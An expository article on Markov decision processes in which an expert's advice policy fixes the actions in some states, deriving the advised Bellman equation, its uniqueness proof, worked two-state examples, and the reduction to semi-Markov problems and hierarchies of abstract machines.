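# Fixing an expert's advice policy in selected states of a Markov decision process, and its effect on the value function

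## Markov decision processes, value functions and advice policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step a decision-maker, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a reward, and the surroundings move to a new state. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error.

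In a standard Markov decision process, the agent chooses an action in every state. In practice, someone else often decides in some states. For example, a hospital protocol may fix the treatment once a reading crosses a threshold, or an operator may take over the controls. The agent then decides only in the remaining states. This can change the value even of states where the agent still chooses, because it may later pass through states where the other party's rule applies.

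### Values and the two Bellman equations

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by five items: a finite set S of states, a finite set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The state must therefore include anything that matters to later events, as well as anything that a rule of behaviour refers to.

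The discount factor γ gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), indicates how far ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.9 it is 10, and the weight falls to half between six and seven steps ahead.

A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value V_π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π throughout. The action value Q_π(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes a, whatever π would have done, and follows π from then on. V_π(s) is therefore the average of Q_π(s,a) over the actions that π selects in s. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, define the advantage of an action as the difference between the two:

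A_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s)

A positive advantage means that taking action a once in state s and then following π gives a higher expected return than following π from s. The advantage measures only this single change, not the effect of also changing the agent's behaviour in other states.

Values obey a recursion that carries the name of Richard Bellman. For a given policy it reads

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_π(s′) ]

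A state's value under a policy is the expected reward there plus the discounted expected value of the next state. With n states, this gives n linear equations in n unknowns, and anyone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can solve them directly.

The best policy has its own equation. In an MDP of this kind at least one deterministic policy attains the highest possible value in all states at once. That highest value is the unrestricted value function V*, and it satisfies

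V*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The Bellman optimality equation replaces the average over actions with a maximum, so the only remaining expectation is over what the environment does (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, but they can be solved by iteration. The method starts from any guess and repeatedly substitutes the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. Chen and colleagues prove, for the version of the equation written in Q, that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the process converges and the solution is unique.

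The maximum on the right-hand side uses V*(s′), which is the value of the next state if the agent acts as well as possible there and in every state after it. This value is wrong for an agent that will not be free to act that way.

### The two-state example

*Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) uses an environment with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions in each, a1 and a2. In s1, a1 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a2 gives no reward and leads to s2. In s2, a1 gives a reward of 10 and a2 gives a reward of −10, and both end the episode.

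There is no discounting, so γ = 1. Chen and colleagues exclude γ = 1 because the sum of rewards could grow without limit over an endless sequence of steps. Here no episode lasts longer than two decisions, and Oren and colleagues note that γ = 1 is the usual choice for problems of limited length.

Working backwards from s2 gives the solution. The better action in s2 gives a reward of 10, so V*(s2) = 10. In s1 the agent chooses between a return of 1 and a return of 0 + 10, so V*(s1) = 10. The best policy takes a2 in s1 and a1 in s2. For comparison, the table also shows the action values for a policy that chooses either action with equal probability in both states.

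| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | Q, best policy | Advantage, best policy | Q, coin-toss policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a1 | 1 | end | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| s1 | a2 | 0 | s2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | a1 | 10 | end | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| s2 | a2 | −10 | end | −10 | −20 | −10 |

The rewards in s1 and the states its actions lead to are the same in both rows for s1, so the values differ only because the policy behaves differently in s2. Under the best policy, a2 is worth 10 and a1 is worth 1. Under the coin toss, s2 has an average value of 0, so a2 is worth 0 and a1 is better by 1. In general, if a policy takes a1 in s2 with probability p, then s2 is worth 20p − 10, and going there beats the sure reward of 1 only when p is above 0.55.

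Plisnier and colleagues built the example to see what different learning algorithms do when someone dictates the wrong action in s2. Answering this requires a way to write down a policy that the agent only partly controls.

### Advised states and the advice policy

Divide the set of states into two parts. In the advised states, C, a rule from outside dictates the action. In the free states, F, which are all the others, the agent chooses. The outside rule is the advice policy π_c, which gives a probability π_c(a|s) to each action in every advised state. A person may supply it, or a program, or it may be a policy that the agent itself followed earlier. Nothing requires it to be good, or deterministic. Joining it to the agent's own policy π gives the composite policy:

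- in an advised state, the probability of action a is π_c(a|s);
- in a free state, it is π(a|s).

Fixing the advice leaves the rewards and transition probabilities unchanged, but the agent can now vary π only in F. The advised value function V_C(s) is the highest expected discounted reward from s among all composite policies. It replaces V* for an agent that must follow the advice, and its Bellman equation averages over actions at states in C and maximises over actions at states in F.

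The composite policy appears in several lines of work. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study a human operator who can interrupt a machine. In their MDP version, the agent follows an "interruption policy" with probability θ·I(s) and its own policy otherwise, where I(s) lies between 0 and 1 and expresses whether state s calls for an interruption. When θ is 1 and I is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, this is exactly the composite policy. Oren and colleagues, working on the theory of learning, ask for the best new policy when an update may alter behaviour only in a chosen set of states. Here the advice policy is the agent's old policy, which stays fixed outside that set. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) divides the states by stages of a repeating cycle, with given policies at some stages and learned ones at the rest.

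The intended action is the one selected by the agent's own policy, and the executed action is the one carried out in the environment. An override occurs when the executed action comes from the advice policy instead. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a rule-based gate between the two actions, which checks vital signs and contraindications before the system applies any treatment. A gate of this type fixes behaviour, in the sense meant here, where its rules also determine the replacement action. If it only rules out dangerous actions, the agent still chooses among the others.

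*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) compares learned treatment policies with two clinical rules, one of which is AT50. AT50 pauses treatment once a logarithmic measurement y falls below log 0.5, resumes it once y is back at 0 or above, and otherwise repeats its previous action. In the paper's comparison, AT50 chooses the action at every step, but one could instead fix only the actions it prescribes at its two thresholds. C would then contain the states with y below log 0.5, where π_c pauses treatment, and those with y at 0 or above, where π_c treats. The agent would decide in the band between. π_c could also follow AT50 in this band, but only if the state records the previous action, since otherwise AT50's choice there is not a function of the state.

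A traffic rule is a simpler example. Let C contain every state in which a car is stopped at a red light, and let π_c put probability 1 on waiting. The agent still chooses its route, lane and speed. A route with many lights then has a lower value than an equally long route with few, and a planner that assumed it could drive through red lights would rank the routes wrongly.

The third case is a human takeover. In driving research, a takeover is when the driver takes control back from the automation, as in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025). Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside, where carrying a box in earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, for a reward of 0. The advised states are those where the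 robot is outside in the rain, and π_c is to stay switched off.

Takeovers by an operator fit the definition less well than written rules do. An operator may act on a hunch, or on something the robot's sensors do not register, in which case no set of states determines when the override happens. For their MDP results, Orseau and Armstrong therefore assume that both the timing of an interruption and the behaviour during it depend only on the current state.

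### Fixing, rewarding, suggesting and imitating

Advice can normally be declined, and *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) uses the word in this sense. There, advice is a signal that a teacher can give without performing the task, and the robot need not follow an instruction it receives. The paper contrasts this with demonstration, where the teacher moves the robot's joints and execution follows automatically. An advice policy fixed in C falls between these categories because it can be given as an ordinary if-then rule, but the agent must follow it.

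Suppose an expert, rightly or wrongly, advises taking action a2 in state s2 of the two-state example. If this action is fixed, the agent takes a2 and receives a reward of −10 on every visit to s2, regardless of what it has learned.

The expert could instead reward the agent for a2. The agent would still choose its own action, and would prefer a1 unless the bonus exceeded 20. Plisnier and colleagues object to this method on safety grounds, because a reward or punishment that comes after an act cannot prevent it. A bonus also affects the value function differently, because the agent counts it like any other reward. With a bonus of 25, the agent values s2 at 15 and will leave s1 for s2, where it earns −10 under the original rewards.

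Suggestions during exploration affect the agent's experience. In the simplest form, which Najar and Chetouani call decision biasing, the advice influences which action the agent tries but does not directly change its internal estimates. In the example, the agent would try a2 in s2 when the expert suggested it, receive −10, and drop the action once the suggestions stopped. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more elaborate scheme that divides each training episode into blocks of equal length and randomly selects whether the expert or the learner acts in each block. The selection does not depend on the state, so there is no set C. The stated aim is a high return for the learner acting alone.

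Imitation trains the agent's own policy to resemble the expert's. The training objective in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts* (2022), for instance, combines earning reward with copying an expert policy. After training, no outside rule selects actions, so nothing guarantees that the agent will take the expert's action in any particular state. The baselines in *DeepEN* (2025), which concerns tube feeding in intensive care, include a deterministic policy written from a professional nutrition society's guidelines and an imitation model trained on clinicians' recorded decisions. The guideline policy gives the prescribed action by construction, whereas the imitation model approximately reproduces what clinicians did, including their departures from the guidelines.

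Whether an expert's interventions are suggestions or a fixed part of the environment depends as much on how long they continue as on what they look like from outside. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes training methods for automated driving in which a human operator takes over in high-risk situations and steers the vehicle back to safety. If the operator leaves after training, the interventions were suggestions, even though the operator took control, and the car should learn the policy that is best when it makes the decision in every state. If the operator stays, the interventions are part of the environment in which the car earns its rewards, and it should learn the policy that does best given those interventions.

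## The Bellman equation when some states are fixed

The advised value function V_C has one unknown for each state, and a set of Bellman equations determines it, as with V* and V_π. They start from the value of a single executed action:

Q_C(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_C(s′)

The next state's value here is V_C(s′) and not V*(s′), so it already reflects the advice that will apply there and afterwards. The value of s itself then depends on who decides in s:

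- in a free state, V_C(s) = max_a Q_C(s,a);
- in an advised state, V_C(s) = Σ_a π_c(a|s) Q_C(s,a).

The first line has the form of the Bellman optimality equation, and the second that of the Bellman equation for a given policy. The two must be solved together, because free states may lead to advised states and advised states may lead back to free ones. If C is empty, the solution is V*. If C contains every state, the agent has no choices left, so the solution is the value of the advice policy.

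Summarising action values differently in different states is an old idea. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with a general operator that may vary with the state. One of their main examples is a two-player game with alternating turns. The equation has a maximum in states where the first player moves and a minimum in states where the opponent moves. An advised state resembles one in which the opponent moves, except that this opponent's behaviour is known in advance and need not be hostile. The combination of a maximum and an average also appears in *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs*, where it varies by stage of a cycle.

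### The two-state example with advice in s2

In the case that Plisnier and colleagues constructed, s2 is the only advised state, and the advice prescribes a2 there. Therefore V_C(s2) = Q_C(s2,a2) = −10. The agent still chooses in s1, where Q_C(s1,a1) = 1 and Q_C(s1,a2) = 0 + V_C(s2) = −10. The maximum is 1, so V_C(s1) = 1 and the best choice in s1 changes from a2 to a1.

The agent can no longer collect the 10 in s2 and can avoid the −10 only by staying away from s2, although nothing in s1 itself has changed.

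Now suppose the advice in s2 is to take a1, the good action, with probability p. Then V_C(s2) is 20p − 10, and V_C(s1) is the larger of 1 and 20p − 10. When p is above 0.55, the best choice in s1 switches back to a2. The last column of the table shows what an agent earns from s1 if it plans with V* and therefore always goes to s2.

| p | V_C(s2) | Best choice in s1 | V_C(s1) | Earned from s1 after planning with V* |
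|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | a1 | 1 | −10 |
| 0.25 | −5 | a1 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | a1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | either | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 5 | a2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | a2 | 10 | 10 |

V_C(s1) stays at 1 for every p up to 0.55, because over that range an agent that starts in s1 does not go to s2. Improving the advice in s2 within that range therefore does not help this agent, though every improvement helps an agent that starts in s2.

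Discounting raises the threshold slightly. The reward in s2 comes one step later than the reward for a1 in s1, so going to s2 is better when γ(20p − 10) exceeds 1, that is, when p exceeds 0.5 + 1/(20γ). At γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.556. If γ is below 0.1, the agent prefers the immediate reward of 1 even when the advice is always right.

### Planning first and applying the advice afterwards

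A developer could instead solve the ordinary problem and add the advice at the end, for example by training a controller without restrictions and then installing an override that replaces its action in certain states. The executed behaviour is still a composite policy, but the choices in the free states come from V*, the optimal value function of the ordinary problem.

In the example with p = 0, this agent computes V*(s2) = 10 and takes a2 in s1. On arrival in s2, the override executes a2 and the agent receives −10, when it could have received 1. The loss relative to the best composite policy is therefore 11 at p = 0, and 11 − 20p in general for p below 0.55. Above that threshold, the shortcut happens to give the right choice in s1, but its forecast is still too high unless the advice is perfect. At p = 0.75, for example, the agent expects 10 but earns 5 on average.

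Computing V* more accurately does not help. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study the general case in which something alters an agent's actions before the environment receives them. They prove that the ordinary Bellman optimality equation has the same solution whatever the alteration. The resulting policy is optimal for the environment without the alteration.

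Forced behaviour can change which action is best in an earlier state, even when the forcing is not limited to particular states. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describe a problem with three states, two actions called l and r, and γ = 0.9. In state y, r is better than l, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9. But r leads towards a state where one of the actions reduces the return. If the agent has to take exploratory actions half the time, it will sometimes take that action, and l becomes better in y, at 58.8 against 58.6. The difference is far smaller than in the two-state example, and planning without regard to the exploration would lose little value here. Singh and colleagues note that the difference can be greater in other environments.

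### Why the equation has exactly one solution

The two-state example has no loops, so one can solve it by starting at the end. In most problems the agent can return to a state it has already visited, and then there is no last state to start from. To show that the equation still has a solution, and only one, it helps to treat its right-hand side as an operation on guesses. Let V be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let

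Q_V(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The advised Bellman operator T_C turns V into a new function T_C V:

- in a free state, (T_C V)(s) = max_a Q_V(s,a);
- in an advised state, (T_C V)(s) = Σ_a π_c(a|s) Q_V(s,a).

A solution of the advised Bellman equation is a fixed point of T_C, meaning a function that T_C leaves unchanged. The proof shows that T_C is a γ-contraction, which means that applying it to any two candidate value functions reduces the distance between them to at most γ times the original distance.

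Let V and W be two guesses at the value function, and let d be the largest absolute difference between them in any state. The rewards cancel in Q_V(s,a) − Q_W(s,a), which leaves γ times an average of the differences V(s′) − W(s′). Each difference is at most d in size, so their average is too, and the two action values differ by at most γd.

Next take a free state s, and let a be an action with the highest value under Q_V. The maximum of Q_W is at least Q_W(s,a), and therefore

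max_b Q_V(s,b) − max_b Q_W(s,b) ≤ Q_V(s,a) − Q_W(s,a) ≤ γd

Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two maxima differ by at most γd, even if different actions attain them.

In an advised state, the same probabilities π_c(a|s) multiply both sets of action values. The difference between the two results is

Σ_a π_c(a|s) [Q_V(s,a) − Q_W(s,a)]

which is again an average of numbers no larger than γd in size. So T_C V and T_C W differ by at most γd in every state, and this completes the proof.

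Chen and colleagues use the same two facts, one about maxima and one about averages, to prove that the two standard Bellman operators are contractions. The bound holds in each state separately, so an operator that uses the maximum in some states and the average in the others is also a contraction. Littman and Szepesvári state the general condition that, in every state, the summary of the action values must change by no more than the largest change in any single action value. They call such a summary a non-expansion, and their examples include the maximum, the minimum, the median and any average with fixed weights.

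The solution is therefore unique. If V and W were both solutions, T_C would leave both unchanged, so the distance d between them would satisfy d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0.

As with V*, iterating T_C from any initial guess shows that a fixed point exists. Each round changes the guess by at most γ times as much as the previous round, so the guesses converge to a limit that T_C leaves unchanged. Chen and colleagues show that such a contraction brings the error below ε after at most (1/(1−γ)) · log(initial error/ε) rounds, where log is the natural logarithm. At γ = 0.9, about 70 rounds are enough to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000. The formula does not include the number of states or the share of them under advice.

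At γ = 1 the contraction argument does not guarantee this, but iteration still works in the two-state example because every episode ends within two decisions. Suppose the iteration starts from V*, which is 10 in both states, and the advice prescribes a2 in s2. The first round lowers the value of s2 to −10 but leaves s1 at 10, because the update for s1 still uses the old value of s2. The effect of the advice moves back one step per round, so the second round lowers s1 to 1. Further rounds change nothing.

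### From the solution to the best free choices

So far the proof shows only that the equation has one solution. It remains to show that this solution is V_C, defined as the highest value that any composite policy achieves. The argument below adapts one that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives for ordinary problems.

Let V be the solution, and let μ be any composite policy. Write T_μ for the operator that averages over the actions of μ in all states. In the advised states, T_μ V equals T_C V, because μ follows the advice there. In the free states, T_μ V is an average of action values, and T_C V is their maximum. It follows that

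T_μ V ≤ T_C V = V

in every state. T_μ also has the property that a guess which is lower everywhere gives a result which is nowhere higher. Applying T_μ repeatedly to both sides therefore never brings the result above V. The repeated applications converge to V_μ, the value of the policy μ, and so V_μ ≤ V. No composite policy does better than V from any state.

A composite policy that picks an action with the highest Q_V(s,a) in each free state satisfies T_μ V = V, so its value is exactly V. The choice in each free state is deterministic, and the same choice is best whichever state the agent starts from. If two actions tie, as at p = 0.55 in the example, the agent may take either.

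Only the agent's part of the policy is deterministic, and the advice can still be random. The agent gains nothing by randomizing its choices in response to random advice. It also gains nothing by changing its policy over time, because T_μ V ≤ V holds at each step for whichever composite policy the agent uses in that step.

### Actions that the advice never takes

Q_C(s,a) is defined for every action in an advised state, including actions with probability 0 under π_c. For example, when the advice prescribes a2 in s2, Q_C(s2,a1) is 10, the expected return from taking a1 once in s2 and then following the composite policy. This value does not affect V_C because a1 has weight 0 in the average over actions.

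The gap between Q_C(s,a) and V_C(s) is the advantage of deviating from the advice once, by taking a in s. In s2 it is 10 − (−10) = 20. This advantage can be smaller than the gain from removing the advice in s entirely. Suppose a machine has one state, running earns 1 per step, idling earns 0, γ = 0.9, and the advice is to idle. Then V_C is 0, and running for one step is worth Q_C = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, because the machine goes back to idling afterwards. Without the advice it could run at every step, for a discounted total of 10. In the two-state example, the advantage equals the full gain because the episode ends immediately after s2.

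Someone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can calculate the value of a deviation directly, but learning it from experience is harder. The textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods*, which covers methods that estimate values by averaging observed returns, explains that a deterministic policy produces returns for only one action in each state, so the estimates for the other actions do not improve. The chapter suggests starting some episodes with an arbitrary state and action, or using policies that give every action a nonzero probability. In an advised state, both require going against the advice. That may be harmless in a simulator, but where the advice is there to prevent accidents, the data on deviations will usually be missing.

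### The equivalent ordinary problem

There is another way to reach the same results, which is to change the environment and leave the agent free everywhere. In each advised state, give every action a the same reward and the same transition probabilities, namely the averages under the advice:

r̃(s,a) = Σ_b π_c(b|s) r(s,b)

P̃(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π_c(b|s) P(s′|s,b)

The free states keep their original rewards and transitions. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent selects an action in every state, but the choice has no effect in C. In each state of C, every action gives the same value, the average in the advised Bellman equation, so the maximum over actions equals that average. The optimal value function of the changed problem is therefore V_C. With the bad advice in s2, for example, a1 and a2 both give −10 there, and the ordinary method returns the values −10 and 1.

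The advice can also be fixed by restricting the actions available in the advised states. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that, when the available actions vary by state, the Bellman equation has a unique solution and a policy is optimal exactly when it picks a maximising available action in every state. Each advised state then has one available action, "follow the advice", whose reward and transition probabilities are averaged over the expert's action probabilities. If the advice is deterministic, this is the prescribed action.

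With either construction, the theory and software for ordinary decision processes apply without new proofs or new code. With a simulator, a programmer does not need to compute the averages, because a few lines of code between the agent and the simulator can check whether the state is in C and, if so, replace the agent's action with one drawn from π_c. *Monte Carlo Control without Exploring Starts*, a set of study notes on reinforcement learning, uses a similar device. The agent there must keep a minimum amount of randomness in its behaviour, and the notes treat this requirement as "moved inside" a new environment.

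The action values of the changed problem refer to intended actions, whereas Q_C refers to executed ones. In the changed problem, a1 in s2 is worth −10 because the environment carries out a2 when the agent intends a1. Q_C(s2,a1) is 10 because a1 is executed. The two agree in the free states, so the agent's best choices there are the same. But solving only the changed problem does not show whether the advice is good, since all actions in an advised state have the same value.

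### What the advice may depend on

The proof assumes that π_c(a|s) is a fixed set of probabilities for each advised state. Advice that also depends on the time or on earlier events violates this assumption, but adding that information to the state usually fixes the problem.

Suppose the expert in the two-state example advises a1 in odd-numbered episodes and a2 in even-numbered ones. Over many episodes the expert advises a1 half the time, and using p = 0.5 gives V_C(s2) = 0 and V_C(s1) = 1. These values are correct for an agent that cannot tell odd episodes from even ones. If the state records whether the episode is odd, there are two versions of s1, and the agent goes to s2 for 10 in odd episodes and takes the sure reward of 1 in even ones, which raises its average to 5.5.

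The same method works when an operator takes over in a dangerous state and keeps control for several steps. The state must then include a counter of the remaining steps, and the advised states are those that trigger the takeover and those where the counter is above zero. This makes the problem larger, because each value of the counter adds another copy of the original states. If the advice depends on the whole history, every possible history may need a separate state, and the equation is then still correct but often too large to solve.

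Advice may instead depend on the agent's own policy, π. Langlois and Everitt allow for this by writing the probability of an executed action as P_A(a|π,s). For a fixed advice policy, P_A equals π_c in the advised states, whatever π is, and π in the free states. Their framework also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy itself, for example by trying to interpret a neural network's internal activity, and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied.

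Some dependence of this kind is harmless. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, a filter removes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The executed action then depends on the agent's policy, but the agent can still put all its probability on the best permitted action. The state's value is the maximum over permitted actions, which is again a non-expansion.

The proof fails if the probabilities in an advised state shift with the agent's estimates, because the step for advised states used the same weights for both guesses. Littman and Szepesvári mention one such case, the Boltzmann average, which weights each action in proportion to the exponential of its value. Two actions worth 2 and 0 have a Boltzmann average of about 1.76. If the first action's value rises by 1, to 3, the average rises by about 1.10, to 2.86. With γ above about 0.91, discounting no longer brings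 that increase below 1, and a round of iteration can push two guesses further apart.

Without the contraction, the equation may still have a solution, but it may not be unique, and iteration may not find it. Langlois and Everitt show that when the override responds to the agent's policy in an arbitrary way, the equations for the executed actions and for the agent's best choices may have no joint solution.

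## Removing the fixed states from the optimisation

The advised Bellman equation has a maximum over actions only in the free states. In the advised states it is linear, so we can solve for their values in terms of the values of the free states. Substituting the solution into the equations for the free states gives a smaller problem without the advised states.

### The elimination formula

Split V_C into two columns of numbers. U holds its values in the advised states, and V_F holds its values in the free states. Three more quantities follow from the advice policy and the environment:

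- r_C is the column of expected rewards in the advised states, with entries Σ_a π_c(a|s) r(s,a);
- P_CC is the matrix of probabilities that one step under the advice leads from an advised state to an advised state, either the same one or another;
- P_CF is the matrix of probabilities that one step under the advice leads from an advised state to a free state.

The Bellman equations for all the advised states together are then

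U = r_C + γP_CC U + γP_CF V_F

Collecting the terms in U gives the elimination formula, in which I is the identity matrix:

U = (I − γP_CC)^−1 (r_C + γP_CF V_F)

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, because it equals the sum I + γP_CC + γ²P_CC² + …, whose terms shrink at least as fast as the powers of γ. Its entry for advised states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ before the process first leaves C, starting from s. At γ = 1 the inverse still exists if, from every advised state, the process is certain to eventually leave C or end.

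Multiplying out the formula separates what the agent can influence from what it cannot:

U = G + M V_F, with G = (I − γP_CC)^−1 r_C and M = γ(I − γP_CC)^−1 P_CF

For an advised state c, G(c) is the expected discounted reward from c until the process reaches a free state. M(c,f) is the probability that this free state is f, with each possible arrival discounted by the number of steps it takes. Neither depends on what the agent does in the free states, so both need to be calculated only once.

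Now substitute U into the equation for a free state s:

V_F(s) = max_a [ r̂(s,a) + Σ_f D(f|s,a) V_F(f) ]

where the sum runs over free states only, and

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_c P(c|s,a) G(c)

D(f|s,a) = γP(f|s,a) + γ Σ_c P(c|s,a) M(c,f)

The weights D(f|s,a) for any one action add up to at most γ, so the contraction proof still applies and the solution is unique. Once V_F is known, U = G + M V_F gives the values of the advised states, and both sets of values are exact.

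In the two-state example, the episode ends in s2, so P_CC and P_CF are both zero and the formula reduces to the expected reward in s2.

Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues calculate the same quantities for a policy fixed inside one region of the state space in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (2013, first published in 1998). They solve one set of linear equations for the rewards and one for each state through which the process can leave the region. With a direct method, the time for each set grows with the cube of the number of states in the region, so for a single problem the elimination may take longer than iterating on the full equation. Elimination is more useful when the advice stays the same while rewards or transitions elsewhere change, because G and M remain valid. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) applies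 a similar reduction to large models made of many sub-processes, summarising each as a single state.

### A worked case with waiting

Suppose an advised state w costs 1 per step. The process stays in w with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to a free state f worth 10, and γ = 0.9. The value U of w satisfies

U = −1 + 0.9 (0.5 U + 0.5 × 10) = −1 + 0.45 U + 4.5

so U = (−1 + 4.5)/0.55, which is about 6.36.

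G and M give the same number. The expected discounted number of steps in w is 1/0.55, or about 1.82, so G is −1.82. M is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, so the value of 10 in f contributes 8.18 to the value of w. If the value of f later became 20, the value of w would be −1.82 + 16.36, or about 14.55, and we could calculate this without solving the equation for w again.

The calculation multiplies the 10 by the average of the discount factors over all possible waits, which gives 8.18. Using the discount factor for the average wait of two steps would incorrectly give 8.1.

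In another free state, g, the agent can either take a sure reward of 6, which ends the episode, or enter w with no immediate reward. Entering w is worth 0.9 × 6.36, about 5.73, so the agent should take the 6.

### One choice that lasts several steps

The reduced problem is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), in which an action can take a variable number of steps. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) defines it by the joint probability P(s′,N|s,a) that action a in state s takes N steps and leads to s′. The Bellman equation then discounts the value of s′ by γ^N instead of γ.

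In the advised problem, an action lasts from one free state to the next. If the agent in g enters w and the process stays there for three steps, that single choice takes four steps. The weight D(f|s,a) is the sum of γ^N P(f,N|s,a) over all durations N. At γ = 1, durations matter only through the rewards collected along the way, and the reduced problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

An agent can also learn the reduced problem from experience, without knowing P_CC or any other probabilities. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects an entry each time the agent tries that action. For an SMDP, Panov and Skrynnik (2018), in *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, give the update in a form equivalent to

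Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ R + γ^τ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s is the free state where the agent chose a, and s′ is the next free state it reaches. τ is the number of steps between them, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. R is the discounted reward collected on the way, r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1). If the episode ends before the agent reaches another free state, the term with the maximum is zero. The table needs no entries for advised states.

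Suppose the agent enters w from g and the process spends two steps there before reaching f. Then τ is 3, R is 0 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71, and the estimate for entering w moves towards a target of −1.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 5.58. Other visits are longer or shorter, and the targets average 5.73, the correct value. Using γ instead of γ^τ would raise the average to −1.64 + 9, about 7.36, and the agent would wrongly prefer w to the sure reward of 6.

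The same mathematics underlies options, a common way to give an agent ready-made pieces of behaviour. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines an option by a policy, a rule for where it may start, and a probability of stopping in each state. The advice policy is like an option that starts whenever the process enters C and stops when it leaves, but it takes away the agent's ordinary actions in C. An agent normally chooses whether to start an option, and if it also keeps all its ordinary actions, it can still find the best unrestricted policy, as Hauskrecht and colleagues point out.

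### Hierarchies of abstract machines

Parr and Russell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, developed an early general form of this reduction. Their hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM) is a program that fixes the agent's behaviour except at marked choice points. It consists of small machines, each with four types of internal state:

- an action state executes an action in the environment;
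- a call state runs another machine as a subroutine;
- a choice state leaves the next machine state open;
- a stop state returns control to the machine that made the call.

A programmer can use such a program to fix all of the choices, some of them, or none. One of Parr and Russell's examples is the instruction to move right or down repeatedly, which leaves only the choice between those two directions.

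With a HAM, whether the agent has a choice may depend on what the program is doing as well as on where the agent is. In a corridor, for example, the agent may have a choice when it first meets an obstacle but none while manoeuvring around it. The state must therefore be a pair: the state of the environment and the state of the program, including any subroutine calls in progress. The free states are the pairs in which the program has reached a choice point. All other reachable pairs are advised states, because only one continuation is possible there.

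Parr and Russell prove that removing these other pairs leaves an SMDP whose best policy is the best one consistent with the program. Their learning algorithm, HAMQ, works on the reduced problem. It accumulates the reward and the discount after each choice point and updates its table only on reaching the next one. With suitable exploration and a suitably decreasing learning rate, it converges to the best choice at every choice point. Panov and Skrynnik's formula for learning with abstract machines uses γ where HAMQ uses the accumulated discount, which is the mistake that made w look better than the sure reward.

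Parr and Russell tested the method in a simulated maze with about 3,600 states, made up of corridors, intersections and obstacles. Each move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise took the agent sideways. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 5, and the discount factor γ was 0.999. The program had three levels. At the top level, the agent chose a corridor. Inside a corridor, it chose among four ways of getting around an obstacle, two that backed away from it and two that followed its wall. The lowest level carried out the chosen manoeuvre.

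When the model of the maze was known, planning took 185 seconds with the program and 4,544 seconds without it. Converting the maze into the reduced problem took another 866 seconds, but the total was still less than a quarter of the time needed to solve the original problem. When the agent had to learn from experience, ordinary Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to match what HAMQ achieved after 270,000, and even after 20,000,000 iterations it had not done as well as HAMQ.

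These results come from one maze on 1990s computers, with a program written for mazes of that kind. Parr and Russell attribute the speed-up to the knowledge the program supplied. The times do not include the work of writing the program.

### Dietterich's comparison

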